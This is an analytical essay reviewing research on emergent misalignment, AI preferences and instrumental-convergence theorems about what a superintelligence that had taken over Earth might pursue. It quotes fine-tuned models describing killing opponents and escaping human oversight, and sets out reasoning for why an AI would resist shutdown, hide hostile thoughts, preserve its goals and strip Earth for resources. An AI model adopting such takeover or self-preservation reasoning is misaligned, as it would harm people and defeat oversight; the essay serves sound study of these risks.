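In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, including what it would do first as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers to the eight main questions were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. One answer about ruling the world began with killing everyone who opposed the model and went on to list a huge army and total surveillance.

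Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) asked models fine-tuned on trivia or code similar questions. When asked what goal they would pursue if no one was controlling them, the trivia models gave answers such as taking over the world, collecting all data and self-preservation. One of the code models said it wanted to be free of human oversight, with enough access to reprogram itself and other AIs. These examples don't show how common such answers were. As the title indicates, the models' descriptions of themselves changed again after further training.

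None of these answers involves anything like a Dyson sphere. They sound like a film villain's plans, which suggests that the models got them from human writing. This is some evidence for familiar values over alien ones, though it is hardly reassuring. The answers are weak evidence about any plans the models might have, because a model asked about ruling the world doesn't have that power and loses nothing by its answer. A novelist could write the same list without planning to act on it.

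Researchers disagree about what the fine-tuning changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment that found a single direction in a model's internal activity that went with misalignment. When researchers added this direction to a normal model, up to 50% of its answers became misaligned. When they removed it from a misaligned model, the misalignment went away. If every model had such a direction, a small mistake in training could turn all of an AI's values bad at once.

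Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is much patchier than that. They fine-tuned several models on bad medical advice, insecure code and other harmful data, then tested them on 822 prompts from real conversations that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. They measured each prompt's distance from the harmful training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, roughly halved the effect. When they took the direction for misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse.

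If Li and colleagues are right, bad habits from one narrow set of training data might fade in a situation as unusual as a takeover, leaving the AI with whatever the rest of its training produced. That is a guess, because they tested chat prompts on fairly small models.

### Agents with nothing to do

Another approach is to give an AI no task and watch what it does. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each for ten cycles. The agents kept their memory between cycles and could affect the outside world only by sending messages to a human operator.

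Seven of the 18 agents gave themselves projects. One, running on OpenAI's o3, read about ant colonies, invented an algorithm in which simulated ants leave a repellent scent on bad routes, wrote code to test it, and found four bugs by reading through the code without running it. Four agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, began by rereading its notes instead, and called this a fascinating result. The other seven mostly philosophized about their own nature. All six agents running on OpenAI's models chose projects, and all three running on Claude Opus chose philosophy.

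No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep itself running after the session. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AIs will want power whatever else they want, because ten cycles of note-taking gave the agents little reason to want it. It also isn't surprising that the agents explored, since the instructions described each one as designed for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore.

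In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found much less activity with plainer instructions such as "Do what you want." They put ten models into simulated public offices, including a hospital ward planning office, and recorded 2,400 runs. In the runs without a set task, the agents read the office's records 97% of the time but produced a document or gave themselves a task only 19% of the time. Many just reread the same files until time ran out. In about a third of these runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. The agents rarely tried to test the system's limits, and did so less often in the offices than in an empty test environment.

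Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both studies. In Szeider's setup it investigated its own mind, while in the offices it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. What an agent does when it is free to choose therefore seems to depend a lot on its environment and on how it is told that it can choose.

Most of the models in the office study were small or old by late 2026, and the passivity may not last. When Kozachek and Srivastava told agents to look at the files and see what needed doing, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the office's real problems in 87% of runs. (It also got facts wrong in 35% of them.)

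In simulated societies, the models again behaved very differently (Fortune, 2026). Agents running on Gemini committed 683 crimes in 15 days. Those running on GPT-5-mini committed two, but their society lasted only a week because they failed to prioritize their own survival. Self-preservation may be useful for almost any goal, but an agent that isn't competent enough to recognize this may neglect it.

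### Whether preferences add up to goals

A superintelligence that reorganized the solar system would need preferences consistent enough to guide a very long plan. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models for such preferences. They had the models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and then fitted a utility to each outcome. An agent that chose at random would have circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models had them less than 1% of the time. When asked open-ended questions, these models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

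Some of the preferences would matter after a takeover. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, though most models moderately liked other kinds of power. Larger models also more strongly disliked futures in which their preferences had changed, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument about keeping final goals. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the models would resist such a change. GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and its choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, a ratio no developer would have chosen.

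GPT-4o also preferred to get money sooner, and its choices fit a hyperbolic discount curve, which falls quickly at first and then flattens out. If such a curve started at 1% a year, something a thousand years away would keep 1/11 of its present value, far more than under a fixed 1% discount. An AI that discounted this way might well wait for a Dyson swarm, but the choices covered delays of only up to five years, and nobody knows whether the pattern would hold for a thousand.

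Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the preferences are as coherent as they look. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test this, they wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. When an outcome's seven versions were compared with the same alternative, GPT-5.4 chose each version at least as often as every worse one in only 41% of cases, or 59% when it had time to reason. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, with 54% and 74%, so coherence didn't simply increase with size.

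The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure, although a model that always rejects all seven passes. But if the order were random and there were no ties, only about one comparison in 5,040 would pass. The models clearly have preferences with some structure, though less than a neat utility function implies.

Even coherent preferences might not motivate a model to act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, told seven models that if their essay or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly, such as saving the lives of people in a country it favored, and others low. Judges who couldn't see the offer preferred the work done for the favored outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Work the models produced after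 simply being urged to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons.

The models wrote worse when the prize would fund something harmful, so some of their values affect their work. But choosing lives in one country over lives in another when asked is apparently different from wanting to save those lives. A model could have thousands of such preferences and still have no goal that it would take over a planet to achieve.

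In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, which gave their choices slightly higher stakes. The models avoided tedious work such as sorting lists alphabetically, and stronger models avoided it more. When one of two otherwise similar questions had an unwelcome honest answer, the models chose the other about six times out of seven. Their favorite questions were ones that Wang and colleagues had built from what models write when they can write anything. The models may have chosen these partly for their style, since they also liked well-written questions, and another language model had written these.

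Wang and colleagues think that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. Developers reward models for doing tedious tasks, and nobody seems to have taught them to dislike real estate work, which came last among nine sectors. This is probably the best evidence so far that training produces preferences nobody chose, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But models from ten providers shared many of these preferences, which suggests a common source, and the human writing they all learned from is an obvious candidate. The preferences are also mild, and they appeared when models chose between two assigned tasks. No one has tested what a model would do if it could refuse both tasks and had control of a planet.

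## What the goals have in common and where they differ

All five goals can lead a superintelligence to protect itself and gather resources, but they differ in how many resources it needs and what happens to people. The table assumes an AI that has taken over the Earth and has the most demanding version of each goal. An asterisk marks entries that would be different for a bounded version of the goal.

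| Goal | Self-preservation | Keeping its goals | Better thinking | Better technology | Resources | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting primes | Yes* | Yes* | No limit* | Yes, mainly computers* | No limit* | Probably lose the Earth* |
| Contacting other superintelligences | For hundreds of millions of years* | Vital, because outposts act alone | Yes, to predict strangers | Yes | A lot, unless it hides* | It might keep brain scans to sell |
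| Defending itself | The whole point | Yes, in its copies too | Some | Yes | More than survival requires* | May lose their sunlight* |
| Exploring physics | Yes, though some experiments endanger it | Yes* | Yes, in place of some experiments | Yes* | A Dyson swarm or more* | It might keep them while they are interesting |
| Keeping its reward high | Almost the only concern* | Yes, since new code could lose the reward | Only for protection | Only for protection* | Depends on how it values the future* | Possible makers of a rival |

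Contact is the odd one out, since an AI would probably want it only as a means to trade or safety.

For every goal in the table, a bounded version would require fewer resources, provided the AI also has some reason to stop checking and improving its work. Bounding the goal protects people less reliably, because even an AI that needs few resources might worry that people would build a rival.

All five goals also concern events long after the takeover, which makes protection and resources useful for each. Five hand-picked examples can't show how many other goals would lead to the same behavior, so several researchers have tried to prove more general results.

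### Taking from one region to spend in another

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, imagine an AI acting in a universe that consists of separate regions. Their model works in steps:

1. The AI divides its resources among the regions. Some actions require particular resources, so a distant region may be out of reach until the AI has built a spacecraft.
2. What the AI does in a region changes that region's state, and may use up resources or produce new ones.
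3. The AI can move the resources it now has to any region for the next step.
4. After the last step, the AI gives each region's final state a value and adds the values up.

The AI follows whichever plan leads to the highest total.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it yields more resources than it uses, as when solar panels produce more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the AI is indifferent to a region, meaning that it values all outcomes there equally. If the region offers a cheap lunch, and the extra resources would improve the result somewhere else, then all of the AI's best plans take resources from that region.

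An AI that cares about the region may also take its resources. If those resources would add more to the AI's total utility elsewhere than any change in the region's state could subtract from it, every best plan takes some of them.

Suppose an AI starts with 20 units of resources and can act in three regions. In deep space it runs computers that search for primes, and each unit it spends there is worth 1. Mining Mercury takes 10 units and yields 1,000. Stripping the Earth, where people live, takes 5 units and yields 100.

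| What the AI strips | Total if it doesn't care about the Earth | Total if a living Earth is worth 30 | Total if a living Earth is worth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 50 | 220 |
| Earth only | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| Mercury only | 1,010 | 1,040 | 1,210 |
| Both | 1,105 | 1,105 | 1,105 |

An AI strips both Mercury and the Earth if it values a living Earth at less than 95, the net gain from stripping the Earth. An AI that values a living Earth at 30 therefore strips both, as does one that doesn't care about the Earth. Mercury yields ten times as much as the Earth, but that doesn't protect the Earth, because the AI can have both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give this answer to the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs will leave people alone.

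An AI with a bounded goal would need less reason to spare Earth. If only the first 500 units of computing were useful to it, Mercury alone would provide more than that, so the AI would spare a living Earth even if it valued Earth at only 1.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square meter of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds another 10⁸ joules in plants and other living things. All the living things on the Earth's land would together hold about as much energy as the Sun emits in 40 microseconds. This would add almost nothing to the energy supply of an AI with a complete Dyson swarm, but by their theorem an indifferent AI would still take it if doing so used up less than it gained. Soares and Christiano could both accept this theorem. The gain from the Earth is so small that even a slight concern for people would outweigh it, and they disagree about whether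 an AI would care that much.

The theorems guarantee only that the AI takes something. To explore how much it might take, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a universe in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The AI can burn a digit to get a unit of energy, which permanently ruins that digit, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it may value them more in some regions than in others. As long as enough 0s remain elsewhere for it to improve, it burns all the digits, or all but one, in any region it is indifferent to. In a region it values, it turns the 0s into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. People who lived in either kind of region and liked its mixture of 0s and 1s would lose that mixture.

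That last result depends on the AI valuing 1s. The general model allows an AI that values a region by how much of the original pattern survives, which would give it a reason to leave that region alone. The philosopher David Thorstad also objects, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, that the value of each region comes from outside the model. Human designers would presumably give people's region a high value, and resources might then flow into it. Thorstad thinks we already knew that an AI that cares nothing for people would treat them badly. By way of comparison, he says that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning.

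Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to state exactly what someone has to deny to believe that a powerful AI would ignore people, and they don't claim their result is surprising. Thorstad's point about designers would be stronger if developers could write a value into an AI directly, but they can only train the AI and hope it learns that value. Even an AI that placed a high value on the region where people live would protect only what it valued about that region.

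The model assumes that the AI stands outside the universe and knows exactly what each action will do, and it can handle other agents only if the AI can predict them. These assumptions are bad for an AI still hiding from its makers but more reasonable once it has taken over and has no rivals on Earth. Even then, it could be wrong about physics or be damaged by a comet.

### Power as a wider choice of futures

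Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes much less about the universe. In the model, an agent faces a finite number of possible outcomes, reached through a tree of choices and chance events. Each plan gives every outcome some probability. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery, and counts an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider set of lotteries.

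He then imagines a "random agent", which maximizes expected utility but whose values are drawn at random. The draw must not favor any outcome in advance or rule out any combination of values, and it must almost never produce an agent that values all outcomes equally. The random draw represents complete ignorance about what an AI wants.

Suppose one position lets an AI either turn the Earth into computers or leave it alone, while another only lets it turn the Earth into computers. A random agent that would rather leave the Earth alone chooses the first position. One that prefers computers can get them from either, so it tosses a coin. If the agent never values the two outcomes equally, it therefore chooses the first position 75% of the time. Tarsney proves that when one position offers everything another does and more, as in this case, a random agent is always more likely to choose it, but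 isn't certain to.

He gets certainty from a stronger condition he calls interiority, which requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. For example, the Earth could become computers, become colliders or stay as it is. In a weak position, the AI can pick any one of these outcomes and give it a 60% chance, leaving 20% for each of the others. In a strong position, it can raise that chance to 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. Every agent that isn't completely indifferent between the outcomes prefers the strong position, including one that wants the Earth left alone.

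An AI might also take a risk to move from the weak position to the strong one. If it values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0, the weak position is worth 0.6 and the strong one 0.8, so it would accept up to a 25% chance of ending up with nothing.

Survival usually increases power in this sense, because an agent that still exists can normally do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries available to an agent, a result closely related to Good's theorem. Tarsney is more cautious about resources such as money and energy, because assuming that they help with every goal requires some idealization.

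Most real choices are less clear-cut, because gaining one ability often means giving up another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A shield lets the AI rule out any one of them, leaving the others with a chance of one third each. A tool lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving the others with one sixth each. An AI for which one outcome is a disaster and the other three are equally good gets an expected utility of 1 from the shield and 5/6 from the tool. An AI that cares about only one good outcome gets 1/3 from the shield and 1/2 from the tool. We can't tell which device a random agent would choose without knowing which kind of AI is more common. Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict a random agent's choices.

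Both an AI guarding a capped reward and one that wants as many primes as possible would want power, but they would build different things with the same material. The first would favor protection, since any future in which its reward signal survives is good enough. The second could always use more computers, so it might accept more danger to get them.

The uncertainty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery over outcomes, so no other position is better for an expected-utility maximizer, and a position close to absolute power is almost as attractive. He expects his results to be more predictive for AIs that have a good chance of near-absolute power than for AIs in a world like ours, where many others can stop even the most powerful people.

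An AI that took over Earth would be much closer to absolute power but still short of it, because it couldn't travel faster than light or be certain of stopping every comet. If it ever had absolute power, it would have no reason to seek more and would bring about the outcome it liked best. Tarsney's results don't help predict which outcome that would be.

One party can also have power over outcomes without taking it from another. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering pizza all like the same toppings, and each would give way if anyone else asked for something different, so each has absolute power over the pizza. People and a superintelligence could share power over the Earth in the same way if they wanted the same things or one side always gave way, but after a takeover people can't make the AI give way.

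### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that moves between states and receives a reward for each. The paper examines what happens to the agent's best plan if the rewards are shuffled among the states.

Suppose a very patient agent can end up in one of three states, one of which is shutdown. Three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. If there were 99 other states instead of two, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the assignments. In this sense, avoiding shutdown and keeping options open is best under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but their theorem doesn't establish that.

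Seeking power can also be a detour. If a long road leads to three towns and a short road leads to only two of them, the long road keeps more options open, but a traveler headed for either of those two should take the short one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal example in which the move that brings more power is best only a third of the time. An AI that wanted to send one short list of primes could use a transmitter that people already know how to build. It would have no reason to take Mercury apart first, unless it wanted the extra certainty.

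### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Convergence?* (published in a journal as *Instrumental Divergence*), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds much weaker tendencies than Bostrom did. Gallow first argues that an AI won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help. Being a billionaire would help him too, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

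After a takeover, an AI faces fewer of the usual costs, since nobody on Earth can resist it or punish it for failing. But Gallow points out that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so to assume that a superintelligence's costs are low is to assume something about its desires. His example is an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Gathering the resources of the solar system first would delay the milk, even if the AI had already taken over the Earth.

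Gallow draws an AI's desires at random from all the desires it could have. He assumes that, before the draw, there is no reason to expect the AI to like one possible future more than another, and that how much it likes some futures reveals nothing about how much it likes others. If the AI then makes a single decision between two courses of action, with no further choices to follow, it is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them kills everybody.

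Gallow does find three biases, one of which is toward actions that leave less to chance. A predictable action's value is averaged over fewer possible futures, so the AI is more likely to rate it very high or very low, and it chooses the action when the rating is very high. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, an AI with three options picks the most predictable one 38% of the time and the least predictable one 29% of the time.

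This bias might lead an AI to get rid of people, whose behavior can be hard to predict. Gallow answers that trying to wipe people out could leave even more to chance, because the result would depend on how they responded. That is a good answer before a takeover, but afterward people can't stop the AI, so their response would matter much less. Even then, a world without people wouldn't necessarily be more predictable in other ways.

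An AI is also biased toward keeping its present desires. Suppose it will choose between two outcomes if it keeps them, but is certain to choose a particular one of the two if it changes them. Keeping its desires then gives it the better of two possible futures, while changing them gives it only one. If the values it assigns to these three futures are all drawn at random in the same way, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

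Gallow's random AI also favors choices that lead to more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, it will take today's only if that is the best of the ten, so it waits 90% of the time. This preference can put it in danger. Suppose it can stop at once or play Russian roulette, with the same choice after each round it survives. Most of the possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so it will probably play.

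Gallow adds that one action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. A person picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably choose neither. Similarly, an AI might be slightly more likely to exterminate people than to take up gardening without being at all likely to do either.

One reader of Gallow's draft objected that by "instrumental convergence" people mean that nearly all of the best plans share a step, which comparing two complete plans doesn't test. Suppose an AI has a million moves in which to adjust the world, and can use one of them to invent a tool that makes every later adjustment ten times as large. Even if any two particular plans are equally likely to suit the AI, nearly all of the best plans could begin with inventing the tool.

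The disagreement is about how an AI values similar futures. Gallow's random AI assigns each complete future its own random value, so it might love a future with a million primes and hate one with a million and one. The tool wouldn't help such an AI, because it leads to just as many futures as any other first move. None of the five goals is random in this way. An AI that wants primes will like both of those futures about equally, so a tool for steering toward such futures will be very useful to it. The reader seems right about goals that anyone could describe in a sentence, even though Gallow's theorems are sound.

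Gallow assumed that an AI's desires are random, and in a reply he asked critics of that assumption which probabilities they would use instead. That is a fair question, but nobody has a good answer, since the probabilities should depend on how developers train AIs. He also wasn't sure which plan the biases he identified would favor in the reader's example, because a plan that begins with new technology leaves more choices open but may leave more to chance.

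Gallow's objection is weaker once an AI has taken over, because by then we know something about its desires. An AI that assigned a random value to each possible future would be unlikely to complete a takeover, unless it happened to like taking over. An AI that did complete one probably had a more ordinary goal that power would help it achieve.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

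- Power would help with many goals.
- Many agents will pursue power.
- Many agents will pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

People who argue that power-seeking AI threatens everyone need the last claim, but Thorstad thinks their arguments mostly support the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power won't necessarily wipe out its competitors, because it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

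If an AI took over by force or deception, whatever scruples it had weren't enough to stop it, which is some evidence that they won't stop it from using the Earth either. The evidence is weaker if people handed over control gradually and willingly. Most bank robbers don't kill anyone, and an AI that was willing to take people's power might likewise refuse to kill them.

Thorstad also doubts that misalignment would often be severe enough. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined an AI that gives everyone tumors because its makers told it to cure cancer as fast as possible. When Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that models understand such instructions, but the gap between what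 models prefer and what they work for suggests that they may not always act on the moral reasons they understand.

He objects to Turner and colleagues' method of counting states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the AI does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland had 98 states and the rest of the world had two, Dreamland would contain the best state in 98% of the shuffles. The reasoning that predicts most AIs will resist shutdown would then predict that most AIs will go to Dreamland and stay there. Either there is an easy way to make AIs safe, or counting states can't tell us much about what an AI will do.

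The second conclusion seems right, because a sensible AI would regard 98 ways of counting sheep as more or less the same, and the number of states in a model depends on who designs it.

A superintelligence that controlled the Earth could build its own Dreamland, and one that sets its reward to the maximum has more or less done so. It might still build defenses, because a comet could destroy the computer running its Dreamland. The theorem doesn't cover this danger, because nothing from outside can end the theorem's Dreamland. Shutdown also becomes a less important example after a takeover, since nobody is left who can switch the AI off.

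Thorstad adds that we learn little about what an agent will do by shuffling its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we add blackmail and murder as options, we can rank the four in 24 ways, and only six put helping first. This doesn't give him a 75% chance of turning to crime, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random, and training doesn't shape an AI's values at random either.

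### What the defenders concede

Defenders of instrumental convergence accept some of this. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes it as a claim about most possible goals, with exceptions, rather than a forecast of what any laboratory will build. For example, if you value a particular oak tree, you won't cut it down for wood, however many other possible goals would favor doing so. Thorstad could agree with both the description and the example.

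Arbital warns against assuming that a strategy is convergent just because it is useful. Buying a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco may be better than not going, but buying a $400 ticket is better still. Similarly, showing that an AI will acquire resources requires arguing that no better plan avoids acquiring them. According to Arbital, this is easy to argue for an unopposed AI that wants paperclips, since a plan that left most of the universe alone would be better only if it produced more paperclips than one that used it all. The same goes for primes, but the argument is harder to make for physics, where a clever measurement might replace a giant accelerator.

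Tarsney's defense is more limited. He takes no position on how hard it is to give AIs good values, and allows that real AIs might turn out to be predictably uninterested in power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an AI, a direct dislike of seeking power is no more likely than a direct liking for it, so power would still have a slight advantage overall. He adds that a small advantage could be enough to worry about, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be alarming.

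The theorems make it reasonable to expect an AI with a large, open-ended goal to want more control. The mathematics doesn't seem to establish much more than that. Whether training would produce such an AI, and whether that AI would also care enough about people to leave them the Earth, depends on how the training works.

### What an AI still needs after takeover

Some convergent behavior makes sense only while people can still interfere. According to Arbital, an ambitious AI would probably resist being shut down, pretend to be friendly and hide hostile thoughts. After a takeover, it would have a reason to keep deceiving people only if deception took fewer resources than other ways of controlling them, or if it wanted approval from them that looked honest.

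The AI still has to protect itself after taking over, but this is easier with no rivals left on Earth. It mostly needs repairs and spare copies, unless it plans far enough ahead to prepare for a threat from aliens.

Keeping its goals unchanged also gets easier, because nobody is left to retrain the AI. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* questions whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals, since an agent that has given up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue it. This may show that changing goals isn't irrational in itself. But an AI planning a thousand-year search for primes can predict that a successor with no interest in primes won't finish the search, so while it still has its goal, it has a practical reason to prevent the change.

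An AI might stop improving its technology and thinking once further gains became too small to matter, and an AI with a small task might never need to improve either.

Expansion probably lasts longest. According to Arbital, an AI will use every joule it can get if, for any plan it has, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. Searching for primes meets this condition, and so does protecting a reward signal if the AI values every year equally and more energy always makes the signal a little safer. The condition fails once an extra joule brings more danger or trouble than benefit.

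### Goals that escape the pattern

The simplest exception is an AI that wants to stop existing. If it is given the chance to switch itself off, it has no reason to gather resources or protect itself before doing so. The wording of the goal matters here too, because an AI that wanted to stay off for as long as possible might take over the Earth to prevent people from switching it on again. An AI that wanted only to switch itself off, and didn't care what happened afterward, would be much safer.

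Arbital's main exception is an AI that does as little as possible. It needs both a penalty for having large effects on the world and a task it can finish in a limited region and time, with limited effort. Without the penalty, an AI could go on checking its work on even a small task forever, and if the task were not limited, a large enough gain could outweigh the penalty.

If an AI that disliked large effects had already taken over, what it did next would depend on what it compared the world with. It might hand power back if it compared the world with how things would have gone had it never existed. But if its standard were the world on the day after the takeover, it might keep people from changing anything. Designers would have to settle which comparison the AI uses before they switched it on.

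An AI could also want to leave particular places alone. In the three-region example, a living Earth was safe once the AI valued it at more than 95. Such protection can fail if the AI comes to gain more from using the Earth, for instance if it discovers a new use for something found only there. A firm rule against touching the Earth would hold whatever the gain. Thorstad suggests a similar rule, under which an AI would ignore any option that people would probably judge morally catastrophic, though he admits that there is much more to say about it.

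Even this goal could lead to the usual expansion, depending on how it is worded. An AI that only refuses to disturb other stars itself can stay at home, but one that wants nobody to disturb them may have to station guards around every star, which would require technology, energy and long-lasting copies of itself. It would expand about as fast as the AI that wanted primes, and an observer might have trouble telling the two apart until the AI that wanted primes began dismantling planets.

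How rare these exceptions are depends on where goals come from. Arbital argues that if we wrote down goals in a simple programming language, few would happen to include both a small task and a penalty for large effects. Developers don't choose goals that way, and many would presumably like to build a modest AI. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote in 2016 that it was "not yet at all clear" how to do so reliably.

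The exceptions should also be rarer among AIs that have taken over than among AIs in general. An AI that wants to stop, do little or leave things alone usually has no reason to take over a planet. It might end up in charge anyway if people came to depend on it and gradually stopped making decisions for themselves, and it might then look for a way to return control to them.
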